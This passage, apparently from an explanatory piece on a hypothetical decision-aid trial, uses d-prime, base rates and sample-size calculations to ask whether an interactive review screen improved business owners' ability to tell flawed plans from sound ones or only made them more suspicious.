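The interactive version seems to have helped, since owners stopped 120 more flawed plans. But they also refused 320 more sound ones, so they may just have become more suspicious of everything. Researchers who study detection separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime). It converts each refusal rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and takes the difference between them:

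- Static: 40% is at -0.25 and 10% is at -1.28, so d′ = -0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03.
- Interactive: 55% is at 0.13 and 20% is at -0.84, so d′ = 0.13 + 0.84 = 0.97.

By this measure, the owners with the interactive version were no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did get better, with d′ rising from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the linked screen. The calculation assumes that people's suspicion follows a bell curve, which is another reason to ask owners which step they objected to.

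The value of making people more suspicious depends on how common flaws are. In this trial 20% of the plans are flawed, but if only 5% were flawed in ordinary use, 1,000 plans would include 50 flawed ones and 950 sound ones. The interactive version would stop 7.5 more flawed plans (15% of 50) and block 95 more sound ones (10% of 950), or about 13 unnecessary refusals for each extra flaw stopped. The extra four minutes per plan would add up to 67 hours, or about nine hours for each extra flaw stopped. That might be worthwhile for moving the firm's entire accounts, but not for renaming files.

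The trial would need about 460 judgments of flawed plans per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Hossain and colleagues' last two screens (32.5% against 24.2%), if all the judgments were independent. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so the trial would need more. If the correlation between one owner's judgments were 0.2 and each owner made four, it would need about 730 judgments per group, or roughly 185 owners.

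Most decision aid trials treat knowledge as a main outcome, and by that standard the invented interactive version, with its 15-point gain, would be a clear success. But the owners would also be more confident in the bad plans they approved. The results would instead support interactivity if owners with the interactive version refused 55% of the flawed plans and still only 10% of the sound ones. That would give a d′ of 1.41, meaning the extra four minutes had improved their judgment.
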